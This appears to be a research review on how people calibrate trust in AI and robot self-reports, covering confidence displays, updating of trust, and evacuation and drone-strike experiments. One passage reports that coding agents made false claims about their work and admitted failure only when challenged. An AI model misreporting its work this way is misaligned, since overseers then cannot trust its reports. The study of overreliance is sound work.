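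An earlier experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, which Fregosi and colleagues cite, found that exaggerated confidence can sometimes improve people's decisions. People sometimes give a moderate probability too little weight, so a stronger statement can push them towards good advice. This works only if the system is more confident when it is right, because exaggeration pushes people towards the mistake when the AI is wrong.

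People may also accept an answer they doubt. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in the responses of a chatbot that 77 people were using for quizzes, summaries and trip planning. Some of the people who relied on it most hesitated over an error and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but still accepted the error. This is a weak check because the follow-up question goes to the same system that gave the wrong answer.

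### Warning people about miscalibration

If people cannot recognise an AI's misplaced confidence by themselves, telling them about it might help. Li and colleagues tested this with another 126 participants and the same three versions of the AI. During practice, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, showed them the correct answer after each photograph, and reported the AI's overall performance at the end.

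This time, 74% recognised the overconfident AI and 76% the underconfident one, so about a quarter misjudged the AI even after the researchers had told them. Participants with the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those without a warning, but they also rejected more right ones. Participants with the underconfident AI still rejected too many right suggestions. Overall, the warnings did not significantly improve participants' results with the AI.

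Some loss of trust in the overconfident AI was reasonable, since people who had taken its 80% at face value should have lowered their expectations to 70%. The reaction to the underconfident AI is harder to justify. Participants learned that it was right more often than it claimed, which should have raised their trust in its suggestions. Instead, their trust in its predictions averaged 4.4 on the researchers' scale, compared with 5.0 among participants who received no warning.

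People seem to have trusted the AI less because they took the news that it misjudged itself as evidence that it was bad at the task. Seeing it make mistakes during practice probably doesn't explain the drop, since participants with the well-calibrated AI received the same kind of feedback about an equally accurate system, and their trust was not significantly lower than in the first experiment. A more useful warning might give the correction, for example "when this system reports 60%, it is right 70% of the time". Li and colleagues did not test such a warning, and their design cannot separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the feedback.

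### Display format and checking

A long answer from a language model may mix well-known facts with guesses, so one confidence figure for the whole answer can hide the guesses. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether a more detailed display makes people more careful. They gave 192 people with university degrees eight hard medical questions, each with an answer written by a small version of GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before making their own decision.

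One group of 48 saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer with its less certain words shaded red. The answers were worded the same for everyone.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Correct |
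|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 4.25 | 66% |
| One score | 66% | 4.09 | 62% |
| Score for each argument | 67% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | 4.16 | 65% |

Shading words according to the model's confidence in each one made people agree with the AI significantly more often. People may have taken a mostly unshaded answer to be mostly reliable, although a model can have high confidence in every word of a false sentence.

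The single score and the argument diagram significantly lowered people's confidence in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI. People who saw the diagram also searched the web for fewer questions (25%, compared with 34% in the group without a display) and were less likely to click on links. One participant said there was no need to verify because the AI had summarised "all key information". The diagram showed the AI's reasoning as well as its uncertainty, so it's unclear which of the two discouraged checking.

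The drop in checking, which Villavicencio and colleagues regard as a risk, was selective. With the diagram, people searched the web for 34% of the questions the AI had answered wrongly and 16% of those it had answered correctly, so the searches they skipped were mostly on right answers, where checking would have gained them little. The single score had a similar effect on self-reported internet searches.

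Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, despite the better-aimed checking. People accepted 52% of the wrong answers without a display, 52% with the diagram, 55% with the single score and 57% with the shaded words. Villavicencio and colleagues offer two explanations. The model's uncertainty estimates were often too low on wrong answers, and they had deliberately kept such cases because current models behave this way. The questions were also hard to settle by searching. One participant reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident afterwards, but got half the questions right.

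## How people weigh a claim against the record and against themselves

However a person reads a machine's stated confidence, she still has to compare the machine with the alternative, which is usually to do the job herself. In a model that Lee and Moray proposed in 1994, people hand a task to automation when they trust it more than they trust their own ability to do the task by hand. With T for trust in the machine and S for self-confidence, both on the same scale, the operator hands over when

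T > S

This comparison is the same as the earlier threshold for relying if a failure is equally bad whoever causes it and steering by hand takes no extra effort. An operator who completes 75% of crossings herself should then send the robot only when its chance of success is above 75%. If steering by hand is slow or tiring, she should send it at a lower chance of success, because comparing success rates alone ignores her time and effort.

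System B from the earlier examples completes 60% of its jobs. Its chance of success is 87% when it reports "ready" and 16% when it reports "not ready". The table shows what three operators would do if they believed these figures.

| Operator's confidence in herself | No report | "Ready" | "Not ready" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, 40% | Hands over | Hands over | Does it herself |
| Practised, 75% | Does it herself | Hands over | Does it herself |
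| Expert, 92% | Does it herself | Does it herself | Does it herself |

A report of "ready" changes only the practised operator's decision. The novice would have handed over anyway, so only "not ready" affects her decision, and neither report affects the expert's. A developer who tested the display only on experts might conclude that nobody reads it.

T and S are operators' beliefs, so either can be wrong. If the expert completes 80% of the jobs and not the 92% she believes, she loses seven successes in every hundred jobs she does herself when System B reports "ready".

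Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found a pattern close to the model's in requests for advice, which are a smaller step than handing over a job. In their study, 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip, and could request advice from ChatGPT. They did so for 81% of the events. A one-standard-deviation rise in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of a request by about five, and the same rise in self-confidence divided them by about five.

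The choice then affected people's confidence. Confidence in the AI rose more among people who had taken its advice, and self-confidence rose more among those who had declined it. These participants got no score for their plans, so their confidence changed without any evidence of how well they or the AI had done. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly chose some of 300 participants to receive advice, which raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves.

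### How outcomes change a belief

When people do see outcomes, there is a standard for how far each one should move them. Suppose an operator believes that a machine succeeds a share m of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen n outcomes. After one more outcome f, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, an ideal reasoner would believe

m + (f − m) / (n + 1)

If m is 90% and n is 9, a failure lowers the belief to 81%, while a success raises it to 91%. After the failure, it takes nine successes in a row to get back to 90%. Trust that falls quickly and recovers slowly therefore doesn't prove bias, since a failure is more informative than a success when people expect success. When they expect a machine to fail, a success is more informative, so trust rises quickly and falls slowly.

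In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) compared people with this standard. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI assistant that was right on 30% of grammar checks, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. They did ten items of each kind, in varying order. For each item, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

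Beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. In the example above, one failure would lower the belief to about 85% instead of 81%. The researchers estimated each person's n by asking beforehand how a right or wrong answer would change their belief, so the standard for how far beliefs should have moved comes partly from participants' own predictions. Noise in those predictions would make updating look slower than it was, but the result hardly changed when the researchers checked the predictions more loosely or more strictly.

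In other experiments, people reacted strongly to failures. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a simulated system with an aid that identified faults. The aid's failures affected people's trust in it and their monitoring of it more than its correct recommendations did. In Muir and Moray's experiments with a simulated process plant, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II*, operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered that trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance.

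The formula predicts that failures will matter more whenever trust is high, so these findings don't show that people overreact to them. Biswas and colleagues do cite research on "algorithm aversion" in which a few visible errors reduced trust by more than the ideal amount. Their own figure of one half is an average over successes and failures, so it doesn't show whether people overreact to failures.

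The timing of an AI's errors also matters. Spitzer and Holstein (2026), in *Believing vs. Achieving*, describe work by Kahr and colleagues in which people tolerated errors better when they came after a period of good performance. An ideal reasoner would do the same. If 99 earlier outcomes support a 90% estimate of the AI's success rate, one failure lowers that estimate by less than a percentage point.

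Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next in Biswas and colleagues' experiment. Participants who finished a task with 10 points more confidence in the AI began the next with 3 to 4 points more, although the AI's accuracy at grammar did not predict its accuracy with pictures. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. That seems too strict, because someone who doesn't know how a system's abilities are related can reasonably treat one task as weak evidence about another. But carry-over is risky with agents that do many kinds of work. A person impressed by an agent's fluent summary of a contract may be too ready to believe its report that it has checked the figures. Biswas and colleagues also describe experiments by Richardson and colleagues in which poor results from one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

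People also hold different beliefs about an AI before they see it do anything. Participants' starting beliefs were about 8 points higher for each extra point they scored on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

Both sides of Lee and Moray's comparison affected whether people delegated. Ten more points of belief in the AI raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and ten more points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Biswas and colleagues write in their introduction that self-confidence made no difference once they controlled for beliefs, but their results contradict this.

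### Judging a machine by what people find hard

Unlike the updating formula, people treat some failures differently from others. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people judge AI as if tasks that are hard for humans were also hard for AI. They call this habit *human projection*.

Suppose a good mathematician solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a poor one solves 80% and 20%. The poor mathematician is 20 times as likely as the good one to fail an easy problem, but only twice as likely to fail a hard one. The good mathematician is three times as likely to solve a hard problem, but only about 1.2 times as likely to solve an easy one, so success on an easy problem is weak evidence of skill. A mistake on an easy problem should therefore lower our trust in a person more than a mistake on a hard one. The same inference about a machine goes wrong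 if the problems that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for people.

Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 school mathematics problems to test whether people expect an AI to struggle with the same problems that people do. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67% on average, but ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how many people got a problem wrong. The 911 participants who predicted its results nevertheless expected it to do worse on problems that people found hard. They only partly judged it as they would a person, since their predictions fell with difficulty about half as steeply as those of 222 participants who predicted another person's results. Participants also lowered their expectations more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. Similarly, people who used an automated aid to detect targets lost trust in it when it missed targets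 that they could easily find themselves.

Projection can also lead people to use a machine for everything or nothing. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while the humans succeeded 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones. It was therefore best to use the AI only for hard problems. But someone who sees it beat people at hard problems, and who believes in a single scale of ability, will expect it to beat them at easy ones too. When the AI had a name and other humanlike features, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, and the mistake led to only about one extra failure in ten easy problems.

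The researchers found the same habit among 905 parents and expectant parents who read real answers from a parenting chatbot called Dewey. The answers they read were all equally useless, but some were more reasonable mistakes than others. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food. Trust fell 75% further after the less reasonable mistakes, and 39% of the people who saw them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Most of Dewey's answers overall were highly useful, so people were rejecting a good system because its mistakes seemed unreasonable.

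People may give a system's most recent embarrassing error too much weight when they judge its self-report. An operator who has watched a robot bump into an open door may dismiss its report that it is ready for a rubble field, even if it has a good record on rubble.

### The general belief and the single case

An operator has a general view of a machine but has to decide whether to rely on it one job at a time. Spitzer and Holstein studied how that general view relates to the individual decisions. For each of 12 people, their 240 participants chose whether to judge that person's income themselves or leave it to an AI that was right 77% of the time. They never saw the AI's answers or learned the results, so they had to judge its fitness in advance, as an operator does. Before starting, they rated their own ability and the AI's. Then, for each case, they rated how well suited they and the AI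 were to it.

People's general ratings of the AI and of themselves anchored their ratings on single cases, so those who thought well of the AI overall also thought it better suited to each case. But without any information about the AI's performance, participants rated it about 10 points higher on single cases (75%) than in general (65%). Spitzer and Holstein call this "AI optimism". The name fits the gap between the two ratings, but 75% is close to the AI's real accuracy, so the general rating may have been the less accurate one. The two questions also used different scales, which might explain part of the gap but not all of it, because participants' ratings of themselves showed no such gap.

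Participants' doubts about themselves influenced delegation more than their confidence in the AI did. Rating themselves 10 points lower than usual on a case raised the odds of delegating it by about 36%, while rating the AI 10 points higher than usual raised them by about 12%. Showing participants where the AI was more and less accurate roughly tripled the weight of the AI rating but did not significantly improve their results. Participants tended to keep cases on which they rated themselves higher than usual, and they did worse on those cases. The study was exploratory and may have been too small to detect modest gains. Still, an AI's self-report that changes how much people delegate could easily leave their results unchanged.

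### Too much weight on one's own evidence

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found an explanation other than distrust for why people override a machine that is usually right. Online participants judged whether statements were true or false, with or without a well-calibrated probability from an AI based on GPT-4o. In the second stage of the experiment, they were right 68.9% of the time without the probability and 72.3% of the time with it. The AI alone would have been right about 73.3% of the time. Participants lost the most accuracy when the AI was confident, because they didn't move far enough towards its answer.

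The researchers estimated how much weight participants gave to the AI's figure and to their own evidence, where the ideal weight for each is 1. The table shows a case in which true and false statements are equally common, the AI puts the chance of "true" at 80%, and a person's independent evidence puts it at 30%. Her final belief comes from raising each set of odds to the power of its weight and multiplying the results.

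| | Weight on the AI | Weight on own evidence | Final belief that the statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Online participants | 0.8 | 1.6 | 44% |
| Radiologists in an earlier study | 0.26 | 0.87 | 41% |

The online participant and the radiologist both reject a statement they should accept, but for different reasons. The participant takes the AI fairly seriously but greatly overestimates the strength of her own evidence. The radiologist gives her own evidence about the right weight but largely ignores the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves.

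Correcting the online participants' overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly reduced the quality of their evidence. The researchers' registered plan did not include the analysis of overconfidence, which assumes that everyone combines evidence by the same rule.

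The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest, which raised accuracy to 74.9%. Hiding the AI's stated confidence on the remaining cases made almost no difference, so it was more useful for choosing who should decide than for persuading the person deciding. People have less to add with newer models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers predict that people would still beat the AI on 13.9% of cases, but by so little that leaving everything to the AI would be nearly as good.

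If people misjudge their own ability, a more convincing self-report from the AI doesn't correct that mistake. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested ways to correct people's self-confidence directly. It helped to give people feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy, and to ask them to consider why they might be wrong, though participants found the second method more demanding. In a later experiment with AI advice, better-calibrated people rejected good advice less often and performed better, but they accepted bad advice just as often, so a more accurate view of their own ability didn't help them recognize when the AI was wrong.

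Seeing how an AI reasons can also change how people judge their own ability. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments, in which 149 German estate agents predicted apartment prices and 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. They could delegate any case to an AI without seeing its prediction. Those who had first seen which factors the AI relied on judged their own ability more accurately, and they delegated more often and more effectively. The effect appeared mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from their own, which made them less sure of themselves.

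### When the report and the record disagree

If a system reports "ready" and then fails, the operator learns about its ability but can easily miss what the failure also shows about the reliability of its reports.

In this example, she doesn't know whether a new machine reports like System A, which gives "ready" before 70% of the jobs it is unfit for, or like System B, which does so before only 20%. She thinks the two are equally likely and knows that either kind completes 60% of its jobs. The table shows what she should believe after one failure.

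| What she has seen | Chance that it reports like System B | Chance of success after the next "ready" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 75% |
| "Ready", then a failure | 22% | 70% |
| "Not ready", then a failure | 73% | 80% |

A failure that the machine had forecast makes its next "ready" more believable. An operator who recorded only successes and failures would treat that failure the same as one the machine had not forecast. In practice, each failure should also lower her estimate of the base rate, which the example holds fixed.

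People can reason this way when an error is obvious, as the readers of the trial transcripts did. They do worse when they have to work out the error from many cases, as in Behzad and colleagues' income experiment.

A system's self-report should sometimes outweigh its record, because the record covers past jobs while the self-report may draw on something new, such as a sensor reading from the corridor ahead. If a robot completes 90% of its crossings but reports "not ready" at the door of one building, its record is a poor reason to overrule that report, particularly if the robot seldom gives it.

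### Apologies, explanations and admissions

After a failure, a machine may display an apology, an explanation or an admission of error. None of the experiments in this section included such a message, so they show how trust falls but not how a message might repair it. We can still work out how much weight people should give each one.

An apology alone should not change how much an operator relies on a system, because any system can display one whether or not it will fail again. If an apology restores her trust, she may become more likely to over-rely on the system, since it is no fitter than before.

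An explanation can be more useful because it may change which past jobs are relevant. If a robot failed because of a cracked lens and someone has replaced the lens, the old failure is weak evidence about the next crossing. But the operator needs to know that the lens was the cause and that the repair worked. An explanation could also make an error look more reasonable, which would probably soften the reaction that Dreyfuss and Raux found, even if the cause remained.

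If an AI system reports a failure before anyone has noticed it, the operator has some reason to believe its later reports of success. She learns little about undiscovered errors if it admits the failure only when challenged, as the coding agents in Yang and colleagues' study did when developers caught their false claims. Even a voluntary admission shows only that the system can recognise a failure afterwards. She would need its earlier forecasts to judge whether it can predict one.

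### Records that never form

People can make these comparisons only if they see outcomes. Biswas and colleagues showed participants the AI's answer and the correct one after every item, even when participants had answered for themselves. People doing hazardous work seldom get such feedback. If a robot fails on average once in 100 crossings, more than a third of operators who use it 100 times will never see it fail. Those operators will trust the robot more than its failure rate warrants, even though they reasoned correctly from what they saw.

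Distrust is even harder to correct than excessive trust, because an operator who never hands over to the system, like the expert in the first table, never sees how it performs. An operator who trusts it too much sees at least some of the consequences.

She has to recognise them, however. If a robot completes 70% of its searches and nobody notices half of its failures, its apparent success rate is 85%. Colombatto and colleagues found something similar on a small scale in their first experiment, where they secretly removed one important step from each piece of advice. People who had asked for the advice included the missing step in only 15% of their plans, compared with 30% for people who had not. Yet those who took the advice came away more confident in the AI.

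More experience would help, but the amount needed grows quickly as failures become rarer. To be 95% sure that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 crossings, an operator would need to see about 3,000 in a row without a failure, under similar conditions. A rescue team may not make that many crossings in the robot's lifetime, and it could lose the robot or a survivor in a single failure.

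## How danger, time pressure and workload change the decision

Suppose now that smoke is filling the building, the survivors have twenty minutes of air, and a second robot also needs the operator's attention. She may decide differently even if the first robot is as good at crossing rubble as before. Fear or hurry can change what she believes about the robot. She may have no time to run a trial or study the camera image. Driving by hand may also become slower or more dangerous, which makes sending the robot a better choice even if her opinion of it hasn't changed. Experiments often record only what people did, so it can be hard to tell which of these changes led to their decision.

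### Higher stakes

Danger can justify relying on a machine less or more. The operator in the earlier example needed a 90% chance of success, and she would need a higher one if a failure could also injure a survivor. But if the survivors will die unless the robot reaches them, and she can't steer it there herself, a success might gain as much as a failure would lose. A 50% chance would then be enough.

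Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, gave thirty participants $50 each and had them defend a no-fly zone in a seven-minute simulation. Each participant controlled four drones on one side of the zone, and an automated partner controlled four on the other. Participants who scored below a set mark would lose $10 in one group and $40 in the other.

The group with $40 at stake intervened more often on the partner's side, which Shaw treats as a sign of lower trust, but the difference could have other causes. A participant earned 50 points if the partner destroyed a high-value enemy on the partner's side, earned 30 for stepping in and destroying it there, and lost 30 if it got through. Assuming the participant would not miss, intervening earned more points on average only if the partner had less than a 75% chance of success, regardless of how much money was at stake.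 People with more to lose may have doubted the partner more, but they may also have worked harder or preferred a certain 30 points to a gamble.

Fewer enemies got through in the $40 group, but its scores were not significantly higher, perhaps because enemies destroyed on the partner's side were worth fewer points. Shaw concludes that high stakes may lead people to under-rely on automation and create unnecessary work for themselves, though some of that work apparently stopped enemies. The partner made no claims about its own fitness, so the experiment can only suggest that an operator with much to lose might also intervene after a system reports that it is ready.

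Risk may affect how much people say they trust an AI more than how much they rely on it. Fahnenstich, Rieger and Roesler compared advice from humans and AI under different levels of risk. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) report in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that high risk in that study lowered people's trust in the AI relative to the human but changed their reliance less.

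### Following a robot in a staged fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) used smoke and alarms to make an emergency feel real. Before the emergency, a robot led each participant to a conference room. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the robot as brightly coloured, with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and controlled by a hidden researcher. On some trips, the robot entered the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the right one.

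While the participants were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the robot, now lit up, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave through the doorway they had come in through, which was marked with exit signs. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform badly minutes earlier.

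Because everyone followed the robot, the experiment could not show whether its earlier mistakes had made people less willing to follow it. The sample was also small. If 13 out of 13 people follow a faulty robot, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 75%.

The researchers tried other kinds of failure with 16 more people. In some cases, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. In others, during the emergency, it wrongly pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. According to R&D World, participants started to question the robot only when it made mistakes during the emergency. Robinette and colleagues found that even then, most people it directed to the dark room did not leave safely the way they had come in.

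People may have been reasonable to disregard the robot's earlier mistakes, since getting lost on the way to a meeting room is only weak evidence that a robot can't find the exits. In the main experiment, the robot also pointed to a real exit, so following it was not clearly a mistake. The dark-room test is better evidence of over-reliance, but few people took part in it.

The participants may not have believed the fire was real. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports several explanations the researchers considered: participants may have known they were safe, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Most were also young, and may have been more trusting of technology. A column in Communications of the ACM, co-written by members of the research team, adds that participants had been told the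 robot would guide them to the meeting room. Some may have assumed this still applied when the alarm went off.

It is also unclear whether danger made people follow the robot, because there was no comparison group without an emergency. In the team's earlier computer simulations, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in danger may explain the difference, perhaps because people under threat are more willing to shift responsibility to the robot. But the staged fire differed from the simulations in other ways, including its use of a physical robot.

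Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, has since warned against assuming that laboratory results will carry over to real emergencies. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), he describes people in emergencies as tense, confused and inattentive. He also cites another group's staged evacuation, in which only about 12% of people followed a physical robot's guidance. The rate evidently depends heavily on the set-up, and neither figure is a good forecast for a real fire.

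People's beliefs about what information the robot had could matter as much as their fear. Wagner told Georgia Tech that people seem to believe robots know more about the world than they really do. Someone who assumed the robot was connected to the building's fire alarms could reasonably follow its directions instead of heading for a familiar door, since the fire might be behind that door.

The robot's pointing arms gave advice, but the sign on its side was closer to a self-report because it stated what the robot was for. The researchers found it concerning that people seemed willing to believe this stated purpose after seeing the robot make mistakes. But every participant saw the sign, so the experiment can't show how much the sign contributed.

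### A robot's claim to know the way out

*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) tested a self-report directly in an online simulation. A robot led participants to a meeting room by an obviously inefficient route that included a figure of eight around office cubicles. An emergency then began, with a countdown on the screen. A crowd ran toward an exit on the left, while the robot pointed to one on the right that was equally far away.

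About 60 people saw each message. The figure for no message comes from the team's earlier study, which used the same simulation.

| Robot's message | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| "Would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last message claimed knowledge that the task required. It persuaded significantly more people than no message or the plain invitation, but its advantage over the other two messages that gave reasons could be due to chance. In a second experiment with about 60 people per message, 42% followed the robot after almost the same claim.

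This claim should have carried little weight. The robot's exit was no closer than the other one, and the robot displayed the same message to everyone in that group, whether or not it was a good guide. Participants could not have known this, but they had just seen the robot take a poor route. More than half of them did not follow it, a very different result from the staged fire. Participants in the simulation were in no danger and could see a crowd going the other way.

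People's own accounts can match their behaviour poorly. Across the four messages, 47% of participants said in the survey afterwards that they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but only about 31% ended up in the corridor leading to its exit.

### Life-and-death judgments under uncertainty

In the evacuation experiments, people could at least compare the robot's directions with a marked door or a moving crowd. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated drone strikes with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 people online, who had much less to compare with the machine's advice. They first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

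In each of 12 rounds, eight aerial photographs appeared for about two thirds of a second each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they were right.

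The robot's responses were random. When it disagreed, students changed their identification 58% of the time and online participants 67% of the time. Students' accuracy fell from 72% on their first answers to 54% after the robot disagreed, and online participants' accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. A machine that only displayed its answer in a text box changed people's identifications almost as often as a talking humanoid robot did.

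Most of this influence came from advice about individual photographs. The robot also described itself at the start as programmed to process such images but fallible. All the participants received this description, so it's impossible to tell whether the admission of fallibility made them more cautious or the mention of relevant programming made them less so.

The behaviour fits Lee and Moray's account, in which people compare their trust in a machine with their confidence in themselves. On a five-point scale, online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 and their own 2.9. Those who rated the robot higher relative to themselves were more likely to change their answers when it disagreed. Switching made sense given these beliefs, but the beliefs were wrong, and participants got no feedback that could correct them.

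Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time. That would have been hard to infer from only 12 rounds. If a person is right 72% of the time, a robot that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the person's, will disagree with them in about four of the 12 rounds. The random robot disagreed in six, and participants didn't know how accurate they were themselves.

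Students who switched to the robot's answer had been less confident in their own, averaging about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 among those who kept their answers. They were no more confident after switching. They relied on the robot's answer while still doubting it, so a high rate of reliance need not mean that people are convinced.

Holbrook and colleagues did not run a low-stakes version of their experiments, so the results don't show that the prospect of killing someone made people rely on the robot more. There is some evidence that it made them rely on the robot less for one kind of decision. Participants were less willing to change "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse, as one would expect if they required stronger evidence to kill than to hold fire. They could take as long as they wanted to decide, so the high rate of switching did not depend on a deadline. The researchers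 acknowledge that the task was not especially stressful and did not resemble real military procedures, and they recommend repeating the work with people who have relevant expertise.

### Deadlines and second tasks

A deadline or a second task can make an operator rely on a machine more without making her trust it more, because it can reduce her own chance of success. In the table, she believes the robot has a 66% chance of success after System A reports "ready". The figures for her own chances are hypothetical, and the example treats failure as equally bad whether she or the robot is driving.

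| Situation | Robot's chance | Her chance by hand | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time | 66% | 75% | Drive by hand |
| Only twenty minutes left | 66% | 50% | Send the robot |
| A second robot to supervise | 66% | 60% | Send the robot |

The robot's 66% figure may not apply under the deadline either, because its "ready" may be based on a longer time limit. The operator needs to know whether the system took the new limit into account.

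Pressure also makes it harder to spare time for checking. In another of Shaw's experiments, 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labelled vehicles as enemy or friendly. For each label, the students could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking.

Suppose a drone's labels are right 70% of the time, its operator loses 10 points for accepting a wrong one, and checking a photograph always reveals the error. Checking then prevents an average loss of 3 points. If each second of her attention is worth one point, a 2.5-second check is worthwhile. If a second task doubles the value of her time, the same check takes 5 points' worth of attention, so she should accept the label without checking. She then relies on the drone more than before, although she still believes it is wrong 30% of the time.

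For some of Shaw's participants, one drone was right 70% of the time and the other three were always right. Those with no information about accuracy trusted and checked all four about equally, which wasted checks on the three perfect drones. Participants who knew the accuracy rates and received feedback gave the weaker drone lower trust ratings, but their overall performance improved only slightly.

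An AI system's self-report could help a busy operator by showing her which jobs to check. But if it doesn't distinguish well between jobs the system will probably get right and jobs it will probably get wrong, it would give her little help in choosing the few she has time to check.

Losing the chance to check can also be a reason to rely on the machine less. At the original stakes, a "ready" from System B was enough only if the system had also passed a trial. Without time for the trial, the operator should drive by hand if that is still possible, because sending the robot would mean treating an unchecked claim as a checked one.

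Reading a self-report takes time too. Nayyar and colleagues compared the short claim about the closest exit with a longer message, which added that the robot knew where the emergency was and could use its camera to find an unblocked exit. The long message added about 7.5 seconds to a simulated evacuation that usually took about half a minute. After reading it, 39% of participants followed the robot, compared with 42% for the short message, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

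Neither Shaw nor Nayyar and colleagues compared short deadlines with long ones or added a second task. The calculations therefore show only how pressure can increase reliance without increasing trust, not how strongly people respond in practice.

### The gap between stated trust and behaviour

In November 2025, Fike and colleagues searched for studies of how trust and reliance change under risk or when an AI's advice conflicts with other information. They found six that met their criteria. Most measured people's attitudes or their willingness to use AI. Only Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck deliberately introduced AI errors, and only Fahnenstich and colleagues varied risk.

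In both experiments, people's reliance changed less than their stated trust. Klingbeil and colleagues' participants reported lower trust after seeing errors but continued to over-rely on the AI. Fike and colleagues suggest that reliance may become fairly stable once people regard a system as credible. This is plausible, but two experiments are too few to show how common such stability is, and most of the studies involved imagined risks with no material consequences.

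Reliance can also reasonably stay the same when trust falls. If an operator would succeed 60% of the time by hand, and her estimate of a robot's chance of success falls from 90% to 80%, she should still send the robot. If her estimate falls from 65% to 55%, she should take over, although her trust has fallen by the same amount. For a yes-or-no decision, reliance should change only when the estimate crosses the operator's threshold, which here is 60%. Fike and colleagues instead ask whether reliance changes in proportion to a system's performance.

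Asking operators how much they trust a robot's report that it is ready is therefore a poor way to predict what they will do in a fire. A drill would reveal more if it recorded whether they sent the robot after each report, how long they had to check it, and how well they could have done the job by hand in that time.

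## How other people and the machine's manner change the decision

The rescue operator rarely decides alone. Her commander may later ask why she let the robot drive, and colleagues may have told her about the last robot that got stuck. The robot may also speak to her in a warm voice or object when she reaches for the controls. Much of this has no bearing on whether the robot can cross the building, but it can still affect whether she accepts its report of "good confidence".

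### Accountability

People are accountable when they expect to be required to justify what they did. Accountability might matter because an automated aid can seem to take over responsibility for a job along with the work. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

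The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of these, compared with 0.2 among students without it. It also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. They were asked about this after the flights, however, so their answers may only describe how they had worked.

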